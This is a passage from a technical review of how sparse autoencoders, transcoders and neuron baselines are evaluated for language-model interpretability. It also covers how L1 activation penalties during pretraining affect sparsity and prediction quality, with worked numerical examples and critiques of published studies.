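Explained variance counts every direction equally, whether or not the model uses it. If half of a layer's variance lies along a single direction, a dictionary that captures only that direction explains 50%. A dictionary can also improve its reconstruction in ways that make no difference to the output. *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (Yıldırım, 2026) fitted SAEs to a small transformer that forecasts time series, with dictionaries from half to four times the size of the layer. The largest dictionary always had a lower reconstruction error than the smallest, but the forecasts made with the two differed by only 0.214% on average.

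The cross-entropy increase avoids this problem, but it depends on how good the model was to begin with. Suppose a plain model has a cross-entropy loss of 3.25, which rises to 3.40 when an SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations at one layer. A regularized model has a loss of 3.30, which also rises to 3.40 with its SAE. The increase has fallen from 0.15 to 0.10, but only because the regularizer made the original model worse by 0.05. The decomposed model predicts no better than before.

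The regularizer hasn't helped someone who plans to study the decomposed model. It has helped a little if the goal is to reduce how much of the original model's performance the dictionary misses, but a weaker plain model might have done the same, which is why step 2 matters. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a slightly smaller plain model has a loss of 3.30, which rises by 0.13 to 3.43 with its SAE. Of the apparent gain of 0.05, 0.02 came from having a weaker model and 0.03 from the regularizer. The full-strength plain model is still worth including in the comparison because it shows how much performance the regularized model gives up, which can also be expressed as wasted compute.

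Loss recovered is the least reliable of the three for comparing models, because its denominator changes with the model. Suppose that setting the layer to zero gives a loss of 3.65 in the plain model and 3.50 in the regularized one, which has come to rely on that layer less. Loss recovered is then 0.25/0.40, or 62.5%, for the plain model and 0.10/0.20, or 50%, for the regularized one. It got worse even though the cross-entropy increase improved from 0.15 to 0.10 for the same SAEs. When zeroing the activations destroys the model, as it does in the residual stream (the running sum that carries information between a transformer's layers), every decent dictionary scores close to 100%. If zeroing gave a loss of 10, the two models would score 97.8% and 98.5%. Papers also define the ratio in opposite directions, so readers should check whether a high or a low number is good.

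A fourth measure, the KL divergence, helps with a smaller problem. An average loss can hide errors that cancel, with some tokens predicted worse and others better by luck. In several of Yıldırım's forecasting tests, the SAE's reconstruction slightly improved the forecasts. The KL divergence measures how far the predicted probabilities have moved from the original ones. It is never negative and is zero only if the probabilities are unchanged, so these changes can't cancel. Reporting it takes no extra work.

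### Whole curves

The result can depend on the sparsity level chosen for the SAE, so the table extends the invented example to four levels, with the cross-entropy increase in brackets.

| L0 | Plain model with SAE | Regularized model with SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.70 (0.45) | 3.58 (0.28) |
| 32 | 3.52 (0.27) | 3.46 (0.16) |
| 64 | 3.40 (0.15) | 3.40 (0.10) |
| 128 | 3.33 (0.08) | 3.36 (0.06) |

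The regularized model has a smaller increase in loss than the unregularized model in every row. Its loss after decomposition is lower at an L0 of 16 or 32, equal at 64 and higher at 128. Some crossing of this kind is expected whenever the regularized model has the higher loss before decomposition, since each curve approaches its own model's loss as L0 grows. In these results, the regularizer helps anyone who needs very sparse explanations and hurts anyone who can use 128 latents per token.

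A penalty on one layer could push the hard-to-decompose computation into neighbouring layers, so that the dictionary at the penalized layer improves but the model as a whole is no easier to decompose. Fitting dictionaries at every layer, and replacing all layers' activations with their reconstructions at once in at least one test, would catch this.

### Activation scale and effective dimension

"Identical settings" can mean different things for two models whose activations differ in size. If every activation is multiplied by c, a dictionary with the same directions has latents c times as large, and the usual SAE loss, with its L1 weight α, becomes

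c²‖x − x̂‖² + cα Σ fᵢ = c² (‖x − x̂‖² + (α/c) Σ fᵢ)

Halving a model's activations has the same effect as doubling the SAE's sparsity coefficient α. A penalty on activation size tends to shrink activations, so an SAE trained with the same α on the regularized model will be sparser and reconstruct less accurately, even if the features have not changed. Rescaling each model's activations to the same average squared length before fitting the SAE removes this problem, and comparing SAEs at equal L0 instead of equal α removes most of it.

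Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) pointed out in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* that the raw SAE loss is no use for comparing models. They divided it by the L1 coefficient α times the size of the largest latent, averaged over tokens. If reconstruction is perfect and each token has k equally strong features, the result is exactly k at any scale. On synthetic data, the normalized loss tracked the true number of active features up to about 20 and then flattened out, which limits its use for language-model SAEs, where L0 is often higher. Simply counting nonzero latents overestimated the true number.

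Effective dimension is harder to correct for. A layer with 512 dimensions may use only a few of them. A common measure is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction. For this layer, it is 512 if the variance is spread evenly over all directions, and about 4 if half the variance lies along one direction and the rest is spread evenly over the others. A regularizer that concentrates activations in fewer directions makes them easier to reconstruct with any method, even one that doesn't look for features, and the model may have discarded features in the process.

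One control is to draw random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as the model's activations and fit the same kind of dictionary to them. These vectors have the same effective dimension but no sparse structure. If the regularizer increases the margin by which the dictionary does better on the real activations than on the random ones, that is evidence in its favour. Deng and colleagues made a simpler comparison with an ordinary Gaussian and found that token embeddings in three families of models were much sparser than the random vectors.

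### Dead latents and unstable dictionaries

A dead latent never fires, or fires so rarely that the researcher decides to ignore it. Most averages leave out dead latents and are distorted as a result.

In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) left the language model, Pythia-70M, unchanged and added a penalty on the squared weights of the SAE. To measure how many latents reappear when the SAE is retrained from another seed, they paired the latents of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings agreed and both cosine similarities were above 0.7.

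In ordinary TopK SAEs, fewer than 2% of the living latents were shared, compared with about 35% with the penalty. But the penalty also killed around 90% of the latents. At an L0 of 40, the ordinary SAE had 16,384 living latents and the penalized one had 1,699. The number of shared latents therefore rose from fewer than about 330 to roughly 600, a much smaller relative increase than the rise in the percentage.

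Jedryszek and Crook also tested steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the activations while the model writes and checking whether the text moves towards the latent's supposed meaning. The success rate was 6.3% with the ordinary SAE and 13.0% with the penalized one. They tried only latents for which a language model could write a valid explanation, which included all 300 sampled latents in the ordinary SAE but only 185 of 300 in the penalized one. Counting the other 115 as failures lowers the penalized SAE's rate to 8.0%. They acknowledge this and suspect that most of the benefit comes from the penalty finding a better dictionary size. Training an ordinary SAE with about 1,700 latents would have tested that explanation, but they did not train one.

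Regularizing the model can produce the same illusion. If training with a penalty leaves fewer features in a layer, a dictionary of fixed width will have more dead latents, and averages over the remaining latents may rise. Experimenters should report the number of live latents, the rule for calling a latent dead, and absolute counts alongside percentages.

Dictionaries vary so much between seeds that several must be trained on each model to support a claim that the regularized model contains a feature the plain model lacks.

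### Feature absorption

A dictionary can also lower its L0 by giving latents messier meanings. Suppose one feature always accompanies another, as "this is a dog" accompanies "this is a poodle". A clean dictionary uses two latents on every poodle token, one for each feature. If the dictionary instead adds the dog direction to the poodle latent, the dog latent can stay off on poodle tokens. The reconstruction is just as good, and L0 falls by one on those tokens. The L1 penalty also falls, from 2 to √2 if the two directions are perpendicular unit vectors and both features have strength 1. This is called feature absorption. The dog latent now means "a dog, except a poodle", so someone who uses it to find every mention of dogs will miss the poodles.

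Absorption improves the L0 curve, so the curve cannot reveal it. A regularizer could also increase absorption, for instance by making some features occur together more often. *SAEBench* (2025), the standard suite of tests for SAEs, includes a separate absorption test, which is one of its more useful tests for judging a regularized model.

### The control with random weights

If an interpretability score is equally high for a model that has learned nothing, it cannot show that a dictionary found learned features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three randomized versions. The first had the model's weights from before training. The second had every weight matrix redrawn from a Gaussian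 with the trained matrix's mean and variance. The third was the same as the second but kept the trained token embeddings. They also ran the trained model with a new random embedding for every occurrence of every token, which should remove all meaning from the input.

One study compared trained and untrained versions of language models by fitting TopK SAEs with an L0 of 32 and scoring 100 latents from each. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent from the text that activated it most. It then used the explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in other passages were the ones that activated the latent. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and untrained versions overlapped, while the scores with random embeddings were close to chance. The reconstruction measures were also broadly similar. In the smallest models, the trained version scored higher, which agrees with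 an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues on one-layer transformers.

Part of the explanation may be that language is already sparse, since most words are absent from most positions. If an input is a sparse combination of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which is a sparse combination of other directions. An SAE can therefore find a clear latent for the word "the" in a network that computes nothing useful. Heap and colleagues also found, in toy experiments, that passing data through a random network can make it look sparser. They leave open which effect matters more.

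One measure that did separate the trained models from the random ones was the entropy of each latent's activation over different tokens. This entropy is zero for a latent that fires on a single token and 3 bits for one that fires equally on eight. In the trained models it rose with depth, as expected if later layers hold more abstract features. In the random models it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way.

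The natural way to apply this control to a regularized model is to randomly redraw the trained weights of both that model and its unregularized baseline, keeping each matrix's mean and variance, and fit dictionaries to the redrawn models too. If the regularized model's advantage remains, it comes from the size of the weights or some other simple statistic, not from anything the model learned. The increase in cross-entropy can't be used for this comparison, because a random model predicts badly with or without an SAE. Token entropy should be reported among the main results, because a penalty could raise interpretability scores by making the model's features more like single words.

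A related control keeps the same model but replaces the dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that baselines with random features match trained SAEs on automated interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing, according to Chanin's summary in the audit discussed next.

### What SAEBench can and cannot detect

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits six of the tests in SAEBench, a suite Chanin helped build. He ran each test five times on the same SAE for Gemma-2-2b, changing only the test's random seed. He then used the spread in scores to calculate how large a difference between two single-run scores must be before it is likely to be real. The table shows some of the results.

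| Test | What it does | Score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent | Classifies texts by language, profession and so on from a single latent; 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| sae-probes, one latent | The same idea with 113 datasets and better-tuned classifiers | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | Predicts from a written explanation when a latent fires | 0.839 | 0.016 |
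| RAVEL, disentanglement | Edits latents to change one fact about an entity and checks that related ones stay the same | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | Trains a biased classifier, removes the latents behind the bias and measures what is left | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | Removes the latents that matter for one class and checks that classifiers for other classes still work | 0.094 | 0.083 |

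These thresholds cover only the noise of the test, not the additional variation between dictionary seeds and between model seeds. Chanin also trained four similar SAE variants from three seeds each. On several tests, a different variant scored best with each seed, and only seven of 34 scores distinguished the four variants with any confidence. Four of those seven were plain reconstruction measures.

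A test can be repeatable without measuring dictionary quality, so Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on synthetic activations with 16,384 known features. Sparse probing tracked dictionary quality fairly well. When the probe used 16 latents to detect a combination of features, its score had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the match between learned and true directions. When the concept was a single feature, almost every SAE scored above 99%, even though the average cosine between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Targeted probe perturbation, at its usual setting, showed no correlation with the match between learned and true directions. Spurious correlation removal scored a perfect dictionary, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones, and with 500 latents removed its correlation with the match was −0.64. Scores on both of these tests also fell as SAEs trained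 for longer on Gemma. Chanin recommends dropping both, and the evidence for doing so seems strong. If a regularization paper reports a gain on only one of them, that is weak evidence that the model has become easier to decompose.

That leaves sae-probes and RAVEL's disentanglement score as the more dependable tests. Automated interpretability is also useful but easily fooled. When sae-probes is used to compare models, a low score may mean that the regularized model has lost the concept entirely, so that no dictionary could recover it. Comparing models this way therefore needs another control, which is to train the same classifier on the raw activations of both models and see whether the concept is still present.

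### A language model whose units are known

Synthetic activations have known features but don't come from language. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes a language model whose features are also known. It is a five-layer transformer with 256 dimensions, trained on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by a language model. Each feed-forward layer has M × 256 neurons, and after the ReLU only the K most active neurons on each token keep their values. The layer's output is therefore always a sum of at most K known vectors, one for each active neuron, which is the kind of structure an SAE is supposed to recover.

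They trained 35 models, with M from 1 to 64 and K equal to 8, 16, 32, 64 or unlimited. The validation loss roughly followed

loss = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

According to this law, cutting the active neurons from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layer 2.3 times wider offsets the increase. The formula is rougher than its R² of 0.944 suggests. For the model chosen for study, with M = 32 and K = 8, it gives a loss of 1.44, but the measured loss was 1.466, and this difference is larger than the predicted effect of halving K. All 35 models used the same random seed, so it is unknown how much of the pattern is noise. Widening the layer also had limits, since 22.9% of the neurons were dead at M = 64 and K = 8.

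The chosen sparse model's neurons were much easier to interpret than those of dense models. GPT-4o-mini described each of 100 randomly chosen neurons from its top examples, then tried to pick out which of 20 new examples made the neuron fire. The score is the share it got right, so guessing gives 0.5. The sparse model scored 0.866, and a dense model with the same loss scored 0.605. A dense model with the same number of neurons scored 0.667, so width alone does not explain the gap. The 95% intervals are about ±0.05, so the gap is much larger than the error from sampling neurons. Neurons that fire rarely may be easier to describe and predict, whatever they represent, which could explain some of the gap.

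Small groups of neurons were also enough to explain single predictions. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons alone gave "eat" 95% of its original probability. Of 16 prompts, 15 reached that level with 50 neurons or fewer, and the median was 12 neurons. In one case, however, a circuit of three neurons reproduced the answer, but removing them still left the answer with 91% of its original probability, presumably because other neurons carried the same information.

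The most important experiment for this topic used layer 2 as a test for dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues fitted an SAE to the layer's output and a transcoder to its input and output. Both had 8,192 latents and an L0 of 8, exactly like the layer itself. For each neuron's true output vector, they found the most similar direction in the dictionary and averaged the cosines:

MMCS = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(uᵢ, rⱼ)

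Here uᵢ are the N true vectors and rⱼ are the learned ones. The transcoder scored 0.709 and the SAE 0.465. A perfect dictionary would score 1, but a useless one would not score 0, because the best match for any vector among 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.24. Several true vectors can also match the same learned direction, which inflates the score.

The SAE did very well by the usual standards. Its normalized squared error was 0.038, so it reconstructed about 96% of the output, and it had the right number of latents and the right L0. It could have represented the true vectors exactly, but it found other directions that reconstructed the activations almost as well. Changing the sparsity rule or the L0 made little difference, with SAE scores between 0.365 and 0.469 in every variant. The transcoder did better in every variant, probably because it also has to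 reproduce when each vector appears, given the layer's input.

A good dictionary score is therefore not evidence that the dictionary has found the units that the network computes with. This is a serious problem for regularized training, because a penalty could lower an SAE's error and L0 without bringing its features any closer to those units. We can't test whether this happens on the Sparse Transformer, because its sparsity comes from its architecture, or on an ordinary model trained with a penalty, because it has no known units to compare with. Transcoders are still a reasonable addition to the protocol, and a gain that appears for SAEs but not for transcoders is suspicious.

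Korznikov and colleagues also did the reverse, training a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer of 8,192. On average, 80% of a sparse neuron's effect was carried by about 20 dense neurons, and each dense neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron responded to body parts, verbs after "they", words such as "again" and expressions of time. Sparse neurons that often fired together tended to share the same dense neurons, much as in feature absorption. This is some of the most direct evidence from a language model that squeezing sparse features into fewer neurons makes those neurons polysemantic.

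### Neurons as a baseline

Most comparisons leave out the decomposition of a feed-forward layer that takes the least compute, which is the layer's own neurons with the small activations removed. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) gives a reason to include it. In 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, many latents were near copies of single neurons, with both the reading and the writing direction at a cosine above 0.6 or 0.7 to those of the same neuron. These latents were a minority of the dictionary, but in late layers they accounted for more than half of all activations. In the Gemma 3 family, their share of late-layer activations was 58% at 1 billion parameters and 83% at 27 billion.

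The latents that didn't match neurons looked less trustworthy. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how the transcoder and the original layer respond to small input changes by taking the cosine between their matrices of derivatives. The whole transcoder scored about 0.3, as did the neuron-matching latents alone, while the remaining latents scored about 0.05. In their TopK transcoders, many of these remaining latents had also barely moved from their random starting directions.

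The neuron baseline uses the layer's own output weights as the dictionary. In these models a neuron's activation is the product of two values computed from the input, so it can be positive or negative, and the baseline counts the two signs as separate latents. It keeps roughly the 50 to 64 largest activations on each token and sets the others to zero. Without further changes, this worked badly. On Gemma 3 4B, the error was larger than the variance of the output. After a single linear map was trained to correct the output, the model's predictions had a lower KL divergence from the original than with transcoders, but the reconstruction error was still much higher. Explained variance and KL divergence therefore rank the two methods in opposite orders, and KL divergence seems the better guide for understanding the model's behaviour.

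The strongest activations of neurons were about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder latents, but their weaker activations were clearly harder. Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested 1,500 two-word phrases. The best transcoder latent fired on the right phrase 76% of the time, and the best neuron almost never did. However, a classifier based on neurons still detected the phrases with an AUC of 0.988 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). A probe can therefore score highly even when no single unit represents the concept, which is a reason to check what the chosen latent fires on.

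Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) give independent evidence that neurons are a serious competitor to SAE latents in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They looked for the smallest set of units in Llama 3.1 8B that makes verbs agree with their subjects. Using a better method for estimating each unit's effect, they found that about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, and that circuits made of neurons were about as small as circuits made of SAE latents. Earlier comparisons had often used the layer's output coordinates instead of its neurons, which made circuits about 100 times larger. Subject-verb agreement is a simple task, so neurons may not do as well on others.

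The neuron baseline matters even more for regularized models than for ordinary ones. An L1 penalty on activations pushes features onto single neurons, so it may improve the neurons more than it does any dictionary. A fair experiment tests thresholded neurons and a newly trained dictionary on both the plain and the regularized model. If the regularized model's neurons do as well as its dictionary, the dictionary is unnecessary. If regularization improves the dictionary, the experimenter should check how many of its latents now match a neuron.

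The number of latents that match neurons also affects the test of stability between seeds. When Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained their transcoders with 32,000 latents from another seed, about 9,800 latents reappeared, and 7,600 of those matched a neuron. A regularizer that aligns features with neurons would therefore probably make dictionaries more similar across seeds, even if the dictionaries contained no information beyond what the neurons already showed.

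## Penalising activations during language model pretraining

The most direct way to make a language model's activations sparser is to add an L1 penalty on its feed-forward neurons to the training loss. Two large studies did this in 2026, one by Sakana AI and NVIDIA and one by Meta. The goal in both was faster models, because a processor can skip the arithmetic for any neuron whose activation is exactly zero. The studies are good evidence on how to apply the penalty and how much it worsens prediction. But neither fitted an SAE or a transcoder to its models, so any claim about how the penalty affects dictionaries rests on argument.

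### The gate and the hidden layer

Most current language models use a gated feed-forward block. From an input x, the block computes

g = σ(W_g x), u = W_u x, h = g ⊙ u, y = W_d h

where σ is an activation function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The entries of h are the block's neurons, and the gate g controls how much of each one gets through. If a neuron's gate is zero, the neuron adds nothing to the output y, whatever its value of u.

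Cetin and colleagues, the Sakana and NVIDIA team, penalise h. With L layers, M tokens and N neurons per layer, they add

λ · (1/L) Σ_l (1/MN) Σ_m Σ_n |h^l[m, n]|

to the cross-entropy loss. Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues (2026), in *Model casting & Low-parameter gating*, the Meta study, penalise the gate g instead. They average over the neurons of a layer but sum over layers:

(λ/N) Σ_l ‖g^l‖₁

The network can lower the penalty by rescaling its weights, and the rescaling that works depends on which vector is penalised. If the gate is a ReLU and the penalty covers only g, halving a neuron's gate weights and doubling its weights in W_u halves that neuron's penalty and leaves h unchanged. Penalising h prevents this, although the network can still shrink h and enlarge W_d. For fitting a dictionary to the block, h seems the better vector to penalise, since the block's output is computed directly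 from it.

The values of λ in the two studies aren't comparable. Lomeli and colleagues used fixed values up to about 0.03, while Cetin and colleagues recommend 0.00002. Lomeli's penalty is also summed over layers, which makes it stronger at the same λ and widens the gap. The studies penalise different vectors, which may account for some of the gap, but Cetin's published formula also seems to leave something out. At the recommended λ, their model's prediction loss rose by 0.042, so the penalty would lower the total loss only if the average activation fell by at least 0.042/0.00002 = 2,100. Since only 911 of the 5,632 neurons were active per token without the penalty, the active ones would have needed an average size of about 13,000. If the code sums over neurons instead of averaging, the figure becomes 2.3, which is far more believable. This is only a strong hint, because training doesn't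 have to end at an exact optimum. Printing the size of the penalty next to the prediction loss would be a sensible check before reusing the coefficient.

### Why the gate has to produce exact zeros

Most current models use SiLU for the gate, which is x times the sigmoid of x. SiLU gets close to zero for very negative inputs but doesn't reach zero. Suppose three neurons have gate inputs of 1.5, −0.5 and −2, and u values of 2, 3 and −1. With a ReLU gate, h is (3, 0, 0) and one neuron is active. With SiLU, h is about (2.45, −0.57, 0.24) and all three neurons are active.

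One can still set the small values to zero after training. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues tried this on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025). On each token they kept the largest entries of a vector until these made up a fraction p of its total absolute value, and zeroed the rest. They then looked for the highest sparsity at which a model kept 99% of its accuracy. In the Gemma models, more entries could be zeroed in the vector h than in the gate or the block's input, and larger models generally allowed more zeros than smaller ones. But the levels were modest, and Lomeli and colleagues cite a ceiling of 40% from this work for a model with 8 billion parameters.

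Adding an L1 penalty to a SiLU model doesn't solve the problem either. Lomeli and colleagues found that the penalty alone produced little sparsity and, at the same λ, hurt prediction more than the penalty combined with a change of activation function. The shape of SiLU probably explains part of this. Its output falls to a minimum of about −0.28 at an input of −1.28 and rises back to zero at an input of zero. An L1 penalty on the output therefore pushes every input above −1.28 towards zero, where the output is small but a slight change in the input can increase it again. It pushes only inputs below −1.28 further down.

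Exact zeros are convenient for interpretability but not strictly necessary, since an SAE can reconstruct a vector with many tiny entries as easily as one with zeros. A zero means that the neuron had no effect on that token, whereas a small value may have had some effect. Exact zeros also let L0 be counted without choosing a threshold.

### Choosing λ

Cetin and colleagues chose λ by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model at eight values from zero to 0.0001. At the highest value, less than one neuron per layer was active on an average token. This kind of search takes a lot of compute, and the chosen value doesn't carry over exactly to other model sizes. Lomeli and colleagues found that at the same λ of 0.03, a model with 1.84 billion parameters was about 10 percentage points sparser than one with 70 million.

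For that reason they set a target sparsity s\* and let training adjust λ. After each step i,

λ_{i+1} = λ_i · α^sign(s\* − s_i)

where s_i is the current average sparsity over all layers and α is 1.03. When the model is too dense, λ rises by 3%, and when it is too sparse, λ falls by about 3%. Starting from 0.001, λ can double in 24 steps and reach 0.03 in 115, so the rule responds almost at once on the scale of a training run. They took it from earlier work on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many parallel feed-forward blocks. With a target of 90%, their dense models ended at about 89% on held-out text.

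Under this rule, λ keeps growing if a model can't reach the target, so the experimenter needs to cap it. The target also applies to the average over layers, so a model can meet it with some layers very sparse and others hardly sparse at all. However, two models trained to the same target end up with nearly the same number of active neurons, which makes their neurons easier to compare than those of two models trained at the same λ.

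### The Sakana and NVIDIA models

Cetin and colleagues trained models of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 billion parameters on 10 to 40 billion tokens of educational web text. The only changes to a standard recipe were the ReLU gate and the penalty. The optimizer was AdamW with a weight decay of 0.1. Accuracy is the mean over seven multiple-choice benchmarks. These are the results for the models with 1.5 billion parameters:

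| Gate | λ | Active neurons per layer, of 5,632 | Cross-entropy | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | 0 | 5,632 | 2.240 | 47.1% |
| ReLU | 0 | 911 | 2.255 | 46.4% |
| ReLU | 0.00002 | 29 | 2.297 | 46.2% |

The ReLU alone leaves 84% of neurons at zero and 911 active. Adding the penalty cuts the active neurons to 29, a factor of about 30, and raises cross-entropy by 1.9%. Compared with the SiLU model, which most developers would otherwise train, the penalised model's loss is 0.057 higher and its perplexity about 6% higher.

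Performance starts to fall just above the recommended setting. Cetin and colleagues report essentially no drop in task performance up to λ = 0.00003, but in their own results accuracy at that value is 44.8%, 1.5 points below the model without a penalty. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because accuracy also fell from 46.6% to 44.7% at the same λ in a second version of the model, which has no gates. They place the start of the decline at about 0.5% of neurons active, or 28 out of 5,632, so the recommended setting, with 29 active, is very close to that point.

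The benchmark average is also not very sensitive to damage, because at least two of the seven tasks could hardly have shown any. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so chance is 20%, and all the models scored between 18.6% and 22.3%. OpenBookQA has four options, so chance is 25%, and the scores ranged from 18.0% to 28.8%. Cross-entropy is the more sensitive measure here, and it did rise.

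With λ fixed at 0.00002, mean accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points at each of the four model sizes, and the number of active neurons fell from 39 in the smallest model to 24 in the largest. Cetin and colleagues made their models larger by adding layers, and the formula divides by the number of layers, so the penalty on each layer was weaker in the larger models. The larger models were still sparser, but they also trained on four times as many tokens, so size may not be the only reason.

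The number of active neurons varied widely across layers and tokens. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the first two layers were the least active and the early-middle layers the most. Within a layer, the token with the most active neurons often had more than ten times the average. Fragments of web addresses such as "doi" and "nih" activated very few neurons, while words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated many, as did the first few tokens of any text. Even at the strongest penalty, a small fraction of tokens activated several hundred neurons. An SAE that allows the same number of latents on every token therefore suits such a layer badly. The penalty also moved the peak of activity from around layer 13 to around layer 6, so layer 10 may have different functions in the penalised and plain models, which is another reason to fit dictionaries at every layer.

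### Dead neurons

At the recommended λ, more than 30% of the neurons in Cetin's models were dead, and the share rose with λ. A neuron counted as dead if it stayed at zero for a whole training step of about a million tokens, so a neuron that detects something very rare would also be counted.

A ReLU passes no gradient when its input is negative. If a neuron's gate input is negative on every token, its gradients from the prediction loss and the penalty are both zero, and its weights in all three matrices stop learning. Weight decay keeps shrinking the gate weights, but these blocks have no bias term, so shrinking the weights can't change the sign of the gate input. The neuron recovers only if the activations from earlier layers change enough to make its gate input positive. The L1 penalty often kills neurons this way because it pushes down every active neuron regardless of how useful it is,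 and few neurons are useful early in training. In Cetin's runs, most of the deaths happened within about the first thousand steps.

They tried two remedies on the 1.5-billion model. The first was to train for 5,000 steps without the penalty and then raise it gradually over the next 5,000. This nearly eliminated dead neurons, but the activity crept back up during training. Even at λ = 0.0003, fifteen times the recommended value, the model ended with 108 active neurons per layer, and raising λ further made training unstable. The second remedy worked better. After every step, they replaced each dead neuron's gate weights w with

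0.9 w + 0.1 z

where z is fresh random noise at the scale of the original initialization. Dead neurons almost disappeared, the number of active neurons stayed at 29, and accuracy was 46.6%. The cross-entropy was 2.298, compared with 2.297 without the remedy.

Reviving a third of the neurons didn't improve prediction, which suggests that the loss in prediction quality comes from allowing so few neurons to be active at a time and has little to do with how many are available. The revived neurons could still matter for interpretability. With 30% of them dead, a layer has about 3,900 living neurons to represent all its features, and features are more likely to share neurons when there are fewer of them.

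### Swapping the activation function partway through

Lomeli and colleagues start from a model already trained with SiLU, replace the gate's activation function, and continue training with the adaptive penalty. The replacement, R-S+, equals SiLU for positive inputs and zero for negative ones. A ReLU would also change the positive side (an input of 2 gives 1.76 under SiLU and 2 under ReLU), so the model would have more to relearn.

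The main experiments use a model with 0.81 billion parameters. One unit of training, T, is 20 tokens per parameter. The model trains for 4T with SiLU, switches function, trains for another 4T, and then finishes with 1T at a falling learning rate. The baseline gets exactly the same extra training but keeps SiLU, which makes this a fairer comparison than most. These are the results:

| After the switch | Cross-entropy | Gate values at zero |
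|---|---|---|
| SiLU (no switch) | 2.145 | none |
| ReLU | 2.159 | 76% |
| R-S+ | 2.153 | 69% |
| R-S+ with adaptive L1, 90% target | 2.160 | 89% |

Cross-entropy is 0.7% higher in the last row. Half of the increase comes from the switch of activation function and half from the penalty. The choice of function alone also changed the sparsity, from 40% with a squared ReLU to 79% with a shifted one. An experiment that introduces a new activation function and a penalty together therefore needs a control with the new function and no penalty.

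On twelve benchmarks the 90% model averaged 0.4 points below its baseline, but this small model was close to chance on the harder ones. Qwen3-1.7B, a stronger model from Alibaba that had trained on far more data, is a better test of how much sparsity harms performance. Lomeli and colleagues applied the same procedure to it and compared it with a copy that had the same extra training without the switch. The benchmark average fell by 1.6 points. Scores fell from 23.8% to 19.5% on HumanEval+, a programming test, and by 3 points on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. The extra training had itself lowered some of these scores by more than the sparsity did. Sparsity did more harm in a mixture-of-experts model, where cross-entropy rose by 4.2% at 89% sparsity.

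Penalising the SiLU model earlier doesn't help. Lomeli and colleagues trained some models with the L1 term throughout the SiLU stage and kept the same λ after the switch. In a model with 70 million parameters and λ = 0.03, the final sparsity was 73.6%, compared with 80.9% when the penalty began only at the switch. In the 0.81-billion-parameter model, sparsity was 88.3% with the early penalty and 88.7% without it, and the early penalty also gave a higher loss, 2.173 against 2.166. They don't explain the effect. One possible explanation, based on the shape of SiLU, is that the early penalty gathers gate inputs around zero, so small fluctuations after the switch can open the gates and fewer stay shut. Plotting the distribution of gate inputs just before the switch would test this.

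These models are much less sparse than Cetin's, at about 90% compared with over 99%. In a layer of 5,120 neurons, 89% sparsity leaves about 560 active on each token, roughly twenty times as many as in Cetin's recommended model. Cetin's ReLU model was already 84% sparse without any penalty. A 90% target may be enough to save computation, but 560 active neurons per token per layer are too many for a person to inspect.

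### Sparse neurons can still have several meanings

An L1 penalty depends on how much a neuron activates, not on how many different features activate it. A neuron that fires on one feature present on 0.5% of tokens incurs the same penalty as a neuron that fires on five unrelated features, each present on 0.1%. In Cetin's sparse model, the average neuron fires on about 0.5% of tokens (29/5,632). If a typical feature appeared on one token in ten thousand, an average neuron could fire on about fifty different features.

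Gated blocks make it particularly easy for features to share a neuron. The gate is never negative, but u can have either sign, so one neuron can add its output direction for one feature and subtract it for another. The penalty on |h| is the same for both signs. Anyone labelling a gated model's neurons should at least look at positive and negative activations separately.

The penalty does work against some kinds of mixing. In the single-neuron example from Bricken and colleagues, the prediction loss was 0.82 if the neuron fired on one of four equally likely features and 0.69 if it fired on two. The neuron fires a quarter of the time in the first case and half the time in the second, so adding a penalty of λ per firing gives total losses of 0.82 + 0.25λ and 0.69 + 0.5λ. Firing on one feature gives the lower total once λ exceeds 0.52, and it stays the best choice until λ reaches 2.25, above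 which not firing at all is better.

So a penalty can make a neuron monosemantic when the network can do without the neuron's second meaning. In this example, prediction loss was 19% higher as a result, about ten times the relative increase that Cetin and colleagues accepted. When the network needs both features, the activity is the same whichever neuron each one is assigned to, so the penalty doesn't help to separate them. In the toy models, L1 likewise reduced polysemantic neurons in one setting and preserved them in another. The penalty does reliably discourage spreading one feature over many neurons.

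### The penalty and the residual stream

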